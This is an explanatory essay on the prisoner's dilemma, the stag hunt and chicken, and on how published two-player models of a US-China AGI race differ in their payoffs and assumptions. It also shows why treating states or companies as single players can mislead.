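# Two-player game models and coordination among many actors in AI

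## Games, equilibria and three standard two-player games

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it to argue about whether the companies and governments behind powerful AI systems can avoid racing one another, and whether AI systems will cooperate when they interact. They usually choose a game with two players who have two options each, most often the prisoner's dilemma and sometimes the stag hunt or chicken. The real settings involve several companies, several states and a growing number of AI agents. A result that holds for two players may or may not hold for five, and checking whether it does requires understanding the two-player result precisely.

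### The basic terms

A player is an actor that makes one choice and has one set of preferences. An action is one of the options open to a player. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. Payoffs need not be monetary or selfish. If a player cares about other people, its payoffs already include that concern. In the table below, the players are Row and Column, each can cooperate or defect, and each cell gives Row's payoff first.

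| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting is therefore Row's dominant action, the one that is best whatever the other players do. The table is symmetric, so defecting is also Column's dominant action.

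A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Formally, Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, calls a combination of strategies *s* an equilibrium point if every player *i*'s payoff *pᵢ(s)* is the highest that *i* can reach while the other players' strategies stay fixed. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) gives a handier test, which is whether anyone would want to reconsider if all players announced their choices at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would drop from 2 to 1. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player could go from 3 to 4 by defecting. The two outcomes where only one player cooperates are not equilibria either, because the cooperator could go from 1 to 2 by defecting.

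A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Moving from mutual defection (2, 2) to mutual cooperation (3, 3) is a Pareto improvement, but moving to (4, 1) is not, because Row gains at Column's expense. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, so neither player gains by switching alone, even though both would gain by switching together.

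### The prisoner's dilemma

The table above shows a prisoner's dilemma. By convention, *T* (temptation) is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* (reward) the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* (punishment) the payoff for mutual defection, and *S* (sucker's payoff) the payoff for cooperating against a defector. Any symmetric two-player game with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* is a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, these values are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

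The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a version of the story in which a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing (defecting), whatever the accomplice does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

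This argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs, not their size. Trust does not weaken it, because a robber who is certain the accomplice will stay silent has as much reason to confess as one who expects betrayal.

### The stag hunt

Trust matters a great deal in the stag hunt. The game comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must choose between a stag they can catch only together and a hare each can catch alone. In Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone yields nothing.

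| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither action is dominant. The best reply to a stag hunter is stag (4 beats 3), and the best reply to a hare hunter is hare (3 beats 0). Both hunting stag is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If the hunters agree to hunt stag, each has reason to keep the agreement as long as the other does, so it needs no outside enforcement. An agreement to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma would collapse without such enforcement.

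There are different reasons to expect each equilibrium. Both hunting stag is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player more than the other equilibrium does. Both hunting hare is risk-dominant, meaning roughly that hare is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. If the other hunter is equally likely to choose either, hunting stag yields an average of 2 (half of 4 plus half of 0), while hunting hare yields 3. In symmetric games generally, defecting is risk-dominant when *T* + *P* > *R* + *S*. Here, hunting hare counts as defecting, and 3 + 3 is greater than 4 + 0. If the other hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average, which exceeds 3 only when *p* is above three quarters.

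Theorists have not agreed on whether players should favor the equilibrium with higher payoffs or the safer one. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten at first gave priority to payoff dominance as a principle of rational choice, but Harsanyi later abandoned this view after reconsidering the stag hunt. Both considerations seem to influence people in laboratory experiments. *To Catch a Stag* (Jagau, 2024) reports an experiment that varied the two separately and found that each affects choices independently of the other. Jagau also concedes that, five decades after Harsanyi and Selten's work, nobody can predict the outcome of real coordination even in simple cases. It would therefore be rash to assume that either higher payoffs or greater safety will determine which equilibrium players reach.

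### Chicken, and what one payoff can do

In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. To cooperate is to swerve and to defect is to drive on. The best result for a driver is to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst is the crash, so the order is *T* > *R* > *S* > *P*. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the last two places. In fact both of the other games are one altered payoff away from the first table:

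| Game | *T* | *R* | *P* | *S* | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | both defect |
| Stag hunt (*R* raised to 4.5) | 4 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken (*P* lowered to 0) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | one cooperates and the other defects |

Raising *R* above *T* removes the reason to exploit a cooperator, and the size of the gap determines which equilibrium is safer. When *R* is 4.5, mutual defection is still risk-dominant (4 + 2 is greater than 4.5 + 1), and a player needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating makes sense. When *R* is above 5, mutual cooperation is both the safer equilibrium and the one with the higher payoff.

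Lowering *P* below *S* instead gives Chicken, in which it is better to give way to a defector than to collide with one. Chicken has two lopsided equilibria, in which one driver goes straight and gets 4 while the other swerves and gets 1. The players' problem is now disagreement about which equilibrium it should be, rather than a lack of trust. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise, which is called a mixed strategy. With these numbers, each driver swerves half the time and averages 2, and they crash in one game out of four.

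Anyone who calls a situation a prisoner's dilemma is making the factual claims that exploiting a cooperator is better for a player than mutual cooperation, and that being the lone cooperator is worse than mutual defection. If only the first claim is false, the game is a stag hunt. If only the second is false, it is chicken. If both are false, cooperating is the dominant strategy, so there is no dilemma.

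### Where the prisoner's dilemma came from

The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, where the two mathematicians worked on military strategy. Nash (1950) first published his definition of equilibrium that same month, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*. According to Holt and Roth, Flood and Dresher wanted to show that Nash's equilibrium would not necessarily predict what people do. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, similarly described the larger programme as a test of how far game theory applies to how people actually behave when they play games or bargain.

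Two colleagues played the game one hundred times in a row. Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that mutual cooperation earned Player 1 half a point and Player 2 a full point, while mutual defection earned Player 1 nothing and Player 2 half a point. Defecting was dominant for both players in any single round, yet Player 1 cooperated 68 times and Player 2 78 times. Player 1, unhappy with the smaller share, defected at regular intervals, and Player 2 retaliated on the next move and wrote complaints such as "The stinker" in the log. One pair of players is weak evidence, but Holt and Roth report that people have often managed to cooperate to some degree in many later experiments. They add that cooperation in such games is hard to maintain, as one would expect when the outcome is not an equilibrium.

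Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw the payoffs on a blackboard at RAND and later made up the story of the prisoners for a talk to psychologists at Stanford. His handout, which Rasmusen (2005) dates to May 1950, was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma". Many writers, including Hofstadter (1983) in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, also credit Tucker with the name "prisoner's dilemma", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now traces its first appearance in print to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

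### One-shot and repeated play

In his comments on a draft of the RAND report, Nash distinguished a single play of the game from a long series with the same partner. Cooperation over a hundred rounds does not show that defecting would be a mistake in a game played only once. In a repeated game, a player who defects today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow, a risk that is absent from a one-shot game.

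In theory, repeating the game a known number of times should not lead players to cooperate. In the last round, there is no future cooperation to protect, so both players defect. Because they will defect then whatever happens earlier, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Flood and Dresher's players followed it only at the end. They cooperated on every move from 83 to 98, then Player 1 defected on move 99 and both defected on move 100.

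The analysis changes if the players never know which round will be the last. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* defines tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for such games, as cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. A player who follows it therefore answers each defection with a defection and goes back to cooperating as soon as the other player does.

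Skyrms analyzed a harsher strategy, Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. He used the payoffs above (4, 3, 2 and 1) and a 0.6 chance of another round after each one, so a game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Two Trigger players earn 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 each. Against Trigger, a player who always defects gets 4 in the first round and then 2 per round for an average of 1.5 more rounds, for a total of 7. The Trigger player gets 1 in the first round and 3 over the rest, for a total of 4. Two players who always defect get 2.5 × 2 = 5 each.

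| | Column plays Trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Trigger | 7.5, 7.5 | 4, 7 |
| Row always defects | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Trigger is now the best reply to Trigger, and constant defection is the best reply to constant defection, so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. This helps, but less than people sometimes claim, because constant defection remains an equilibrium. With these numbers it is also the risk-dominant one, since it earns 7 against Trigger and 5 against constant defection, for a total of 12, while Trigger earns 7.5 and 4, for a total of 11.5. If the chance of another round falls below one half, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. If it rises above two thirds, Trigger becomes risk-dominant. The calculation also assumes a single opponent, so retaliation always hits the player who defected. In a group, it may hit someone else.

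### What a two-by-two table leaves out

Nash's 1951 paper defines equilibrium for games with any number of players, and its one extended application is a simplified poker game for three. The payoff table is limited to two players because it assigns one to the rows and the other to the columns. It therefore leaves out any third party who could mediate or join one player against the other.

The table also allows each player only two actions, and adding a third can change the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an optional prisoner's dilemma in which either player may decline to play, giving both a payoff between *P* and *R*. If that payoff is 2.5 in the first table, staying out is better against a defector (2.5) than defecting (2), so defecting is no longer dominant and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. The players may still fail to cooperate, since both staying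 out is an equilibrium, but each would then get 2.5 rather than the 2 from mutual defection.

In the table, both players choose at once, or at least without knowing each other's choice. Letting one move first does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, as David Hume saw in the eighteenth century with his example of two farmers. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help once his neighbour's harvest is in, so he gives none, and both lose their crops. In the stag hunt, letting one move first solves the problem, because the first hunter can go for the stag knowing that the second will want to follow. In chicken, whoever moves first wins, because the other driver can only swerve or crash.

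Nash's theory assumes that each player acts without collaborating or communicating with any other. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports experiments in which pairs who could not communicate drifted to the worse equilibrium of a coordination game. Non-binding messages before play moved pairs towards the better equilibrium, but how much they helped depended on the payoffs. The results support the game theorist Robert Aumann's argument that an agreement is fragile when each player has a strict preference about what the other does. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hare hunter does not care what the other hunter chases, and so has no motive to lie about going for the stag. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4.5, 4, 2 and 1, even a player who means to defect wants the other to cooperate, and so would promise to cooperate whatever they planned to do.

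Finally, in a payoff table both players can see each other's payoffs, while real players often have to guess them. This hardly matters in a prisoner's dilemma, because each player needs only its own payoffs to know that defecting is dominant. It matters a lot in the other two games. Suppose Row has the stag hunt payoffs and Column has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Column will defect, and Row will too if it knows Column's payoffs, though it would have been glad to cooperate with a partner with the same payoffs as its own. If Row only suspects that Column has these payoffs, the outcome depends on how strong the suspicion is. Harsanyi extended Nash's equilibrium to such games of incomplete information, but the extension requires probabilities for the other player's possible payoffs, and a small error about those payoffs can matter. For example, if the other payoffs are 4, 2 and 1, a rival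 who values mutual cooperation at 3.9 is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who values it at 4.1 is in a stag hunt.

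## How two-player games are used in arguments about AI races

The argument that an AI race is unavoidable usually assumes two rivals, typically the United States and China, that can both build very powerful AI. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate, even though both would be better off if they both held back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued along these lines in a 2024 essay that any arms control treaty would be unstable because each side would be too tempted to break it and reach superintelligence first.

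The conclusion follows from the premises because they describe a prisoner's dilemma. The premise that accelerating is always better combines two claims: a country does better by accelerating alone than under mutual restraint (*T* > *R*), and if its rival accelerates, it does better by accelerating too (*P* > *S*). The remaining premise is that mutual restraint is better than mutual acceleration (*R* > *P*). The argument also assumes that there are two rivals and that each acts as one player, but most of the published disagreement is about the payoffs.

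### The three claims about payoffs

The case for *T* > *R* depends on what the winner gets. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the reasoning as follows. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, is feasible soon, and whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. On this argument, a nation's security depends on who gets AGI first, and some rival is already racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, because this probably requires a large lead, which is hard to keep when rivals can steal models, sabotage projects or bomb data centres.

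*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that the winner of a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) would gain a decisive advantage, and argues that this advantage makes winning dangerous. ASI is AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. If it can overwhelm a superpower's armed forces, a state that loses control of its own ASI is helpless against it. Rivals who see the project coming have reason to attack before it is finished. The few people in charge of the system would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which threatens the liberal democracy that an American project is supposed to protect.

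Companies and governments behave like racers, but their behavior doesn't establish what the payoffs are. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor. She compares the racers to chess champions who play aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

The claim that *P* > *S* has fewer critics. Once a rival accelerates, most of the danger exists anyway, and holding back only makes defeat more likely. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that AGI differs from nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb and keep it in reserve, but if building AGI and using it are the same act, the loser has nothing left to retaliate with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races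 makes its rival more likely to do so. This may well be true, but it is not captured by the payoff table, which assumes that neither player's choice affects the other's.

The claim that mutual restraint is better than mutual acceleration (*R* > *P*) rests on the dangers of racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, for example, that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. On the other side, AGI could bring large benefits in medicine and economic growth, which would arrive sooner with faster development, and safety research may need advanced systems to study. Anyone who finds these arguments strong enough should rank mutual acceleration above mutual restraint. If both players rank them this way, there is no dilemma, because accelerating gives both the outcome they prefer.

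### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, put these considerations into one small model, published by RAND. Two identical countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development (restraint) and an accelerated pace that gives less weight to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The model has four parameters:

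- *A* is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- *x* is the chance that a country wins if it holds back while its rival accelerates. It is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, each wins half the time.
- *c* is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

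The payoffs are then averages over who wins:

*T* = (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*

*R* = (*A* + *B*)/2

*P* = (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c*

*S* = *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*

Subtracting *R* from *T* leaves (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*. The product (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is a country's average gain from the better odds of winning that acceleration gives it. If this gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than *c*, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

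Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2, so the game changes when *c* passes 2.

| Shared cost | *T* | *R* | *P* | *S* | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | prisoner's dilemma |
| *c* = 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | stag hunt |

Restraint is still risky past that threshold. In any stag hunt, a player should hold back only if its confidence that the other will do so exceeds (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)). With these values of *A*, *B* and *x*, the formula reduces to 2/*c*. When *c* is 3, the required confidence is two thirds, so acceleration is still risk-dominant. It falls to one half when *c* is 4 and to one fifth when *c* is 10.

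*P* remains 2 points above *S* however large *c* becomes, because both countries lose *c* in full as soon as one of them accelerates, even if the cautious country wins. A second accelerator therefore adds no further danger. If the countries lost *c* only when an accelerating country won, restraint would become the dominant action once *c* exceeded 8. If one accelerator reduced everyone's payoff by 1 and two reduced it by 4, the payoffs would be *T* = 7, *R* = 6, *S* = 3 and *P* = 2, making the game chicken. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they reach that judgement with *c* held fixed. They acknowledge elsewhere that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one, and that this would change the game.

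The model's conclusion for policy is that the United States and China will keep accelerating unless both come to believe that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first. Even then, each would need a way to verify what the other was doing, because in every version of the model a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

### Restraint in a race with many rounds

Countries can revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also analyse a repeated version, which has a final prize, unlike an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both countries choose a pace. With probability *p*, nobody develops AGI, both collect an interim return from ordinary progress, and they play again. With probability 1 − *p*, one of them develops AGI, the payoffs above apply, and the game ends.

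When the game has repeated rounds, the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint. Under the strategy that Skyrms called Trigger and Abraham and colleagues call grim trigger, the first acceleration ends restraint for good. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs (*c* = 1) and interim returns of zero, two countries that always hold back get 6 each on average. A country that accelerates first gets 7 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it arrives later, because by then the rival is accelerating too. Its average is 7 − 2*p*, where *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and this is less than 6 whenever *p* is above one half. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, accelerating first yields 5.2 and restraint holds, but at 70% it yields 6.4 and restraint fails.

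Interim returns complicate this. Let each country earn *C* per round if both hold back and *D* if both accelerate, and let a lone accelerator earn *F*. Restraint then survives if

*c* + (*p*/(1 − *p*))(*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is the lasting loss from triggering the punishment, and the right side is the gain from cheating for one round. When AGI is probably many rounds away, *p*/(1 − *p*) is very large, so whether restraint lasts depends on whether *C* is greater than *D*. Abraham and colleagues conclude that long-term restraint is possible for high enough *p* as long as *C* is greater than *D*. They do not estimate either number, and it is not obvious that *C* is greater, since faster development may bring saleable products sooner. With *p* at 0.9, *C* at 0.5, *D* at 1 and *F* at 1.5, the left side is −3.5 and the right side is 0.65, so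 restraint fails.

The model also keeps *p* constant, which the paper lists among the assumptions to relax. If AGI becomes more likely with every round, *p* eventually drops below the level needed for the threat to work. If countries can foresee when this will happen, interim returns are zero and *c* = 1, then backward induction rules out restraint from the first round. The threat works best when AGI is distant and its date is uncertain.

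### Other readings of the same race

Katzke and Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma in favour of a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The other two payoffs, 2 and 0, seem to be swapped. Read in the usual order, the table gives 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to one that defects alone. Cooperating would then be better whatever the rival did, which contradicts the paper's text. If the lone defector gets 2 and the lone cooperator 0, the game is a stag hunt, and a state does better by cooperating if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will cooperate.

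An example elsewhere in *The Manhattan Trap* is much less encouraging. In it, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own ASI at 10%. It sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI if it does not, and regards that outcome as equally bad, so it builds. On these figures, holding back makes sense only if the United States is more than 90% sure that China will hold back too. Including war and the concentration of domestic power, which the example leaves out, would lower the required confidence, but Katzke and Futerman give no numbers for calculating by how much. They argue that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. That gap is *R* − *P*, but the required confidence depends on *R* − *T* and *P* − *S*. If defeat by a rival is as terrible as advocates of racing believe, *S* is very low, and a state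 needs to be very confident that its rival will hold back, however attractive mutual restraint may be.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the stag hunt by revising the racing advocate's payoffs, which start at *T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0. They first lower *P* to 1 to reflect the dangers of racing, which leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower *T* to 3, the same as *R*, because of doubts about decisive advantage. Racing is no longer strictly better against a cautious rival, but it is never worse. Only their last change, raising *R* to 5 because cooperation reduces risks and brings benefits of its own, produces a stag hunt. They caution that only the order of the numbers matters. To answer the argument for racing, a critic therefore has to show that winning alone is worse than mutual restraint, not just that a mutual race would be bad.

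*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, models how the probability of losing control changes the game. If nobody builds ASI, both sides get 0. If someone does, there is a probability *q* of doom, in which case both sides lose *D* (here the harm from doom, not an interim return). Otherwise, the winner gains *W* and the loser loses the same amount. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is as bad as victory is good, *q* must exceed 50%, roughly the figure Ash says deterrence would require. If doom is nine times as bad, *q* need only exceed 10%.

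If *W* = 10 and *D* = 90, building alone is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 at *q* = 5%, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At *q* = 20%, building alone is worth 8 − 18 = −10, and the game is a stag hunt. The post correctly notes that how bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect which game applies, but it does affect how much trust is needed. At *q* = 20%, a side should pause if it is at least 44% sure that the other will too. If losing is worth −50 instead of −10, it needs to be 71% sure. One commenter questioned whether leaders would see doom as so much worse than victory is good, since a leader who expects ASI to defeat ageing might gain a very long life by building it quickly.

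In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the rivals are equal. One state is the frontrunner and the other the laggard, and each either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, which in this model means uncontrolled artificial superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth less when the winner's advantage is greater. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1.

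Their first plot assumes that a safe loss is worth nothing and that states are fairly certain what it takes to build ASI. For equally capable rivals, their formulas then give two thresholds. If *C* is below about 1.6, both race. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9, pausing is best whatever the rival does. The RAND model has no equivalent of this last region because in that model the cautious country's victory does not avert the shared cost. In their other two plots, which assume more technological uncertainty or a smaller advantage for the winner, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8.

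A gap in capability can produce an equilibrium that no symmetric stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma has. When *C* is 2, the game between equals is a stag hunt. But if one state has a lead of 0.2 on the scale Roussel and colleagues use, the only equilibrium is for the frontrunner to pause and the laggard to race. The frontrunner does not want to risk catastrophe because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it will probably lose unless it cuts corners.

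Roussel and colleagues add that states are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, so a moratorium may be closer to their self-interest than people assume. They cite experts' open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes between 2023 and 2025. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government thinks losing control would be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues also say that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

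The table below compares the models. The last column shows how sure a player must be that the other will hold back before it is willing to do the same.

| Model | *T* | *R* | *P* | *S* | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, *c* = 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | prisoner's dilemma | never enough |
| Abraham and colleagues, *c* = 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | stag hunt | 67% |
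| Katzke and Futerman, entries swapped | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | stag hunt | 11% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, first table | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma | never enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, last table | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | stag hunt | 33% |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, *q* = 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | prisoner's dilemma | never enough |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, *q* = 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | stag hunt | 44% |
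| Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals, *C* = 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.06 | stag hunt | 79% |

Nobody has measured any of these payoffs, so none of the models establishes which game the race is. The stag hunts also differ widely in how confident each side must be that the other will cooperate, so calling the race a stag hunt is little help in predicting whether an agreement would last.

The models also differ in what they assume restraint leads to. In the RAND model, two cautious countries still get AGI, but without the shared harm. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause likewise ends with one state winning safely. In the forum post, two sides that pause get nothing. Someone who thinks a slower path leads to safe AI will therefore disagree about *R* with someone who thinks it leads to no AI, even if they agree about every danger of racing.

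### Assumptions the models share

In all of these models, the players choose simultaneously. If one country could visibly hold back first, that would solve the stag hunt (*c* = 3), as it would for Rousseau's hunters, but not the prisoner's dilemma (*c* = 1). Katzke and Futerman think the data centres an ASI project needs would be easy to observe, which is a reason to doubt that states would have to choose without seeing what the others do.

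The models also give both players the same estimate of the risk. If one country puts *c* at 1 and the other puts it at 3, and each knows the other's view, the first has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the second has stag hunt payoffs, and both accelerate. Restraint is possible only if both countries believe the risk is high.

The basic models treat the rivals as identical, except for the one with a frontrunner and a laggard, and all of them allow only two actions. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third: a state continues development but puts more effort into safety. They expect this to be the rational choice only in a narrow range of circumstances.

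All of these models have two players, though their payoffs differ, making the race a prisoner's dilemma in some and a stag hunt in others. Abraham and colleagues list games with more players among the extensions they have not attempted, and note that the actual race involves private firms and additional states. Roussel and colleagues also leave this extension to future work. They consider two players a reasonable simplification for now because much of the necessary computing infrastructure and talent is concentrated in a few places, but they acknowledge that more states may become capable of building ASI. Based on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, they expect that adding players would narrow the conditions under which a moratorium is rational.

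## Treating states, companies or all AI systems as one player

The RAND model gives the United States one choice of pace and one payoff for each outcome. In practice, the president, Congress, the courts and several competing developers all affect the pace of American AI development, and China has its own companies, ministries and factions. Political scientists use the term "unitary actor assumption" for treating such a group as a single player.

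Treating a group as one player assumes that it has consistent preferences and the power to bind its members. If its preferences are inconsistent, no set of payoffs can describe what it wants. If it cannot bind its members, some of them may accelerate after the group has chosen restraint. A group can meet one of these requirements without the other. The members of a cartel may agree on a price and still undercut one another, while an army may obey every order even though its commanders cannot agree on what to order.

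### Groups without consistent preferences

Suppose three equally large factions decide a country's AI policy by majority vote. The country can race, sign a treaty with its rival, or pause on its own.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | race | treaty | pause |
| B | treaty | pause | race |
| C | pause | race | treaty |

Each ranking makes sense. Faction A wants to win, but would rather sign a treaty than stop alone. Faction B fears the technology more than it fears the rival. Faction C would like to stop, but it expects the rival to cheat on any treaty and would rather race than be bound by one.

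A and C prefer racing to a treaty, A and B prefer a treaty to a pause, and B and C prefer a pause to racing. Each majority is two to one, so the country's preferences form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. No payoffs can represent these preferences, because racing would need a higher number than the treaty, the treaty a higher number than the pause, and the pause a higher number than racing.

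The country's choice then depends on the order of the votes. If it first votes between a treaty and a pause, the treaty wins and then loses to racing. Starting with racing against a treaty leads to a pause, and starting with a pause against racing leads to a treaty. If the factions vote sincerely, whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three options by leaving it out of the first vote.

A divided group's preferences do not always form a cycle. If faction C preferred a treaty to racing, the treaty would beat both alternatives and be the country's clear favourite. A single leader with full authority also avoids the problem, but the payoffs in the model are then the leader's. In an interview with Filan (2025), published as *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib said that one explanation for wars is that a leader's private payoffs can differ from what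 is good for the country.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

Even a government that knows what it wants may be unable to deliver it. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) analysed international negotiations as two-level games, in which leaders who need formal or informal ratification at home play a domestic game and an international game at the same time. One of his cases is the Treaty of Versailles, which President Wilson negotiated in 1919 and the US Senate refused to approve.

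Suppose two governments are negotiating limits on AI development, with strictness measured from 0 to 10. The first country's legislature would ratify anything from 0 to 5, and the second's anything from 3 to 8, so a treaty between 3 and 5 is possible. If lobbying by developers lowers the first legislature's limit to 2, no treaty can pass in both countries, even if both leaders would accept 4.

Unlike the failure in the prisoner's dilemma, this one occurs even though neither government wants to exploit the other, so better verification would not help unless it also changed minds in the legislature. Domestic opposition can even help a negotiator. If the first legislature's limit is 3, the only possible treaty is at 3, which suits a government that wanted loose limits anyway.

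A modeller could try to keep the two-player table by subtracting domestic costs from each government's payoffs. That works if the costs are fixed, but not if the negotiation can change them, for example when one government offers trade concessions to win over the other country's industries.

### When two players are enough

A model can safely reduce many actors to two under three conditions. One is that each bloc has consistent preferences and can bind its members to its choice. The United States and China meet this condition only partly. The US federal government could restrict developers on its territory, but it would need laws that pass Congress and survive in court. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) lists California's 2024 bill among proposals to regulate AI. The state legislature passed that bill, but the governor vetoed it. China's government faces fewer formal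 checks but still relies on officials and companies to carry out its orders.

If a government cannot bind its developers, competition among them may determine how fast the country develops AI, even if nobody chose that speed. Salib and Goldstein note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement comparing the risks of AI to pandemics and nuclear war, yet their companies are still racing. A Chinese promise of restraint would do little to slow an American developer that is mainly worried about another American developer.

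A single company is closer to being one player, because its management can direct its staff. But a model of one developer against "the other developers" wrongly treats the others as one player unless they can bind one another. For that, either a government would have to impose common rules or the developers would need an agreement that a court would enforce, which competition law may prevent.

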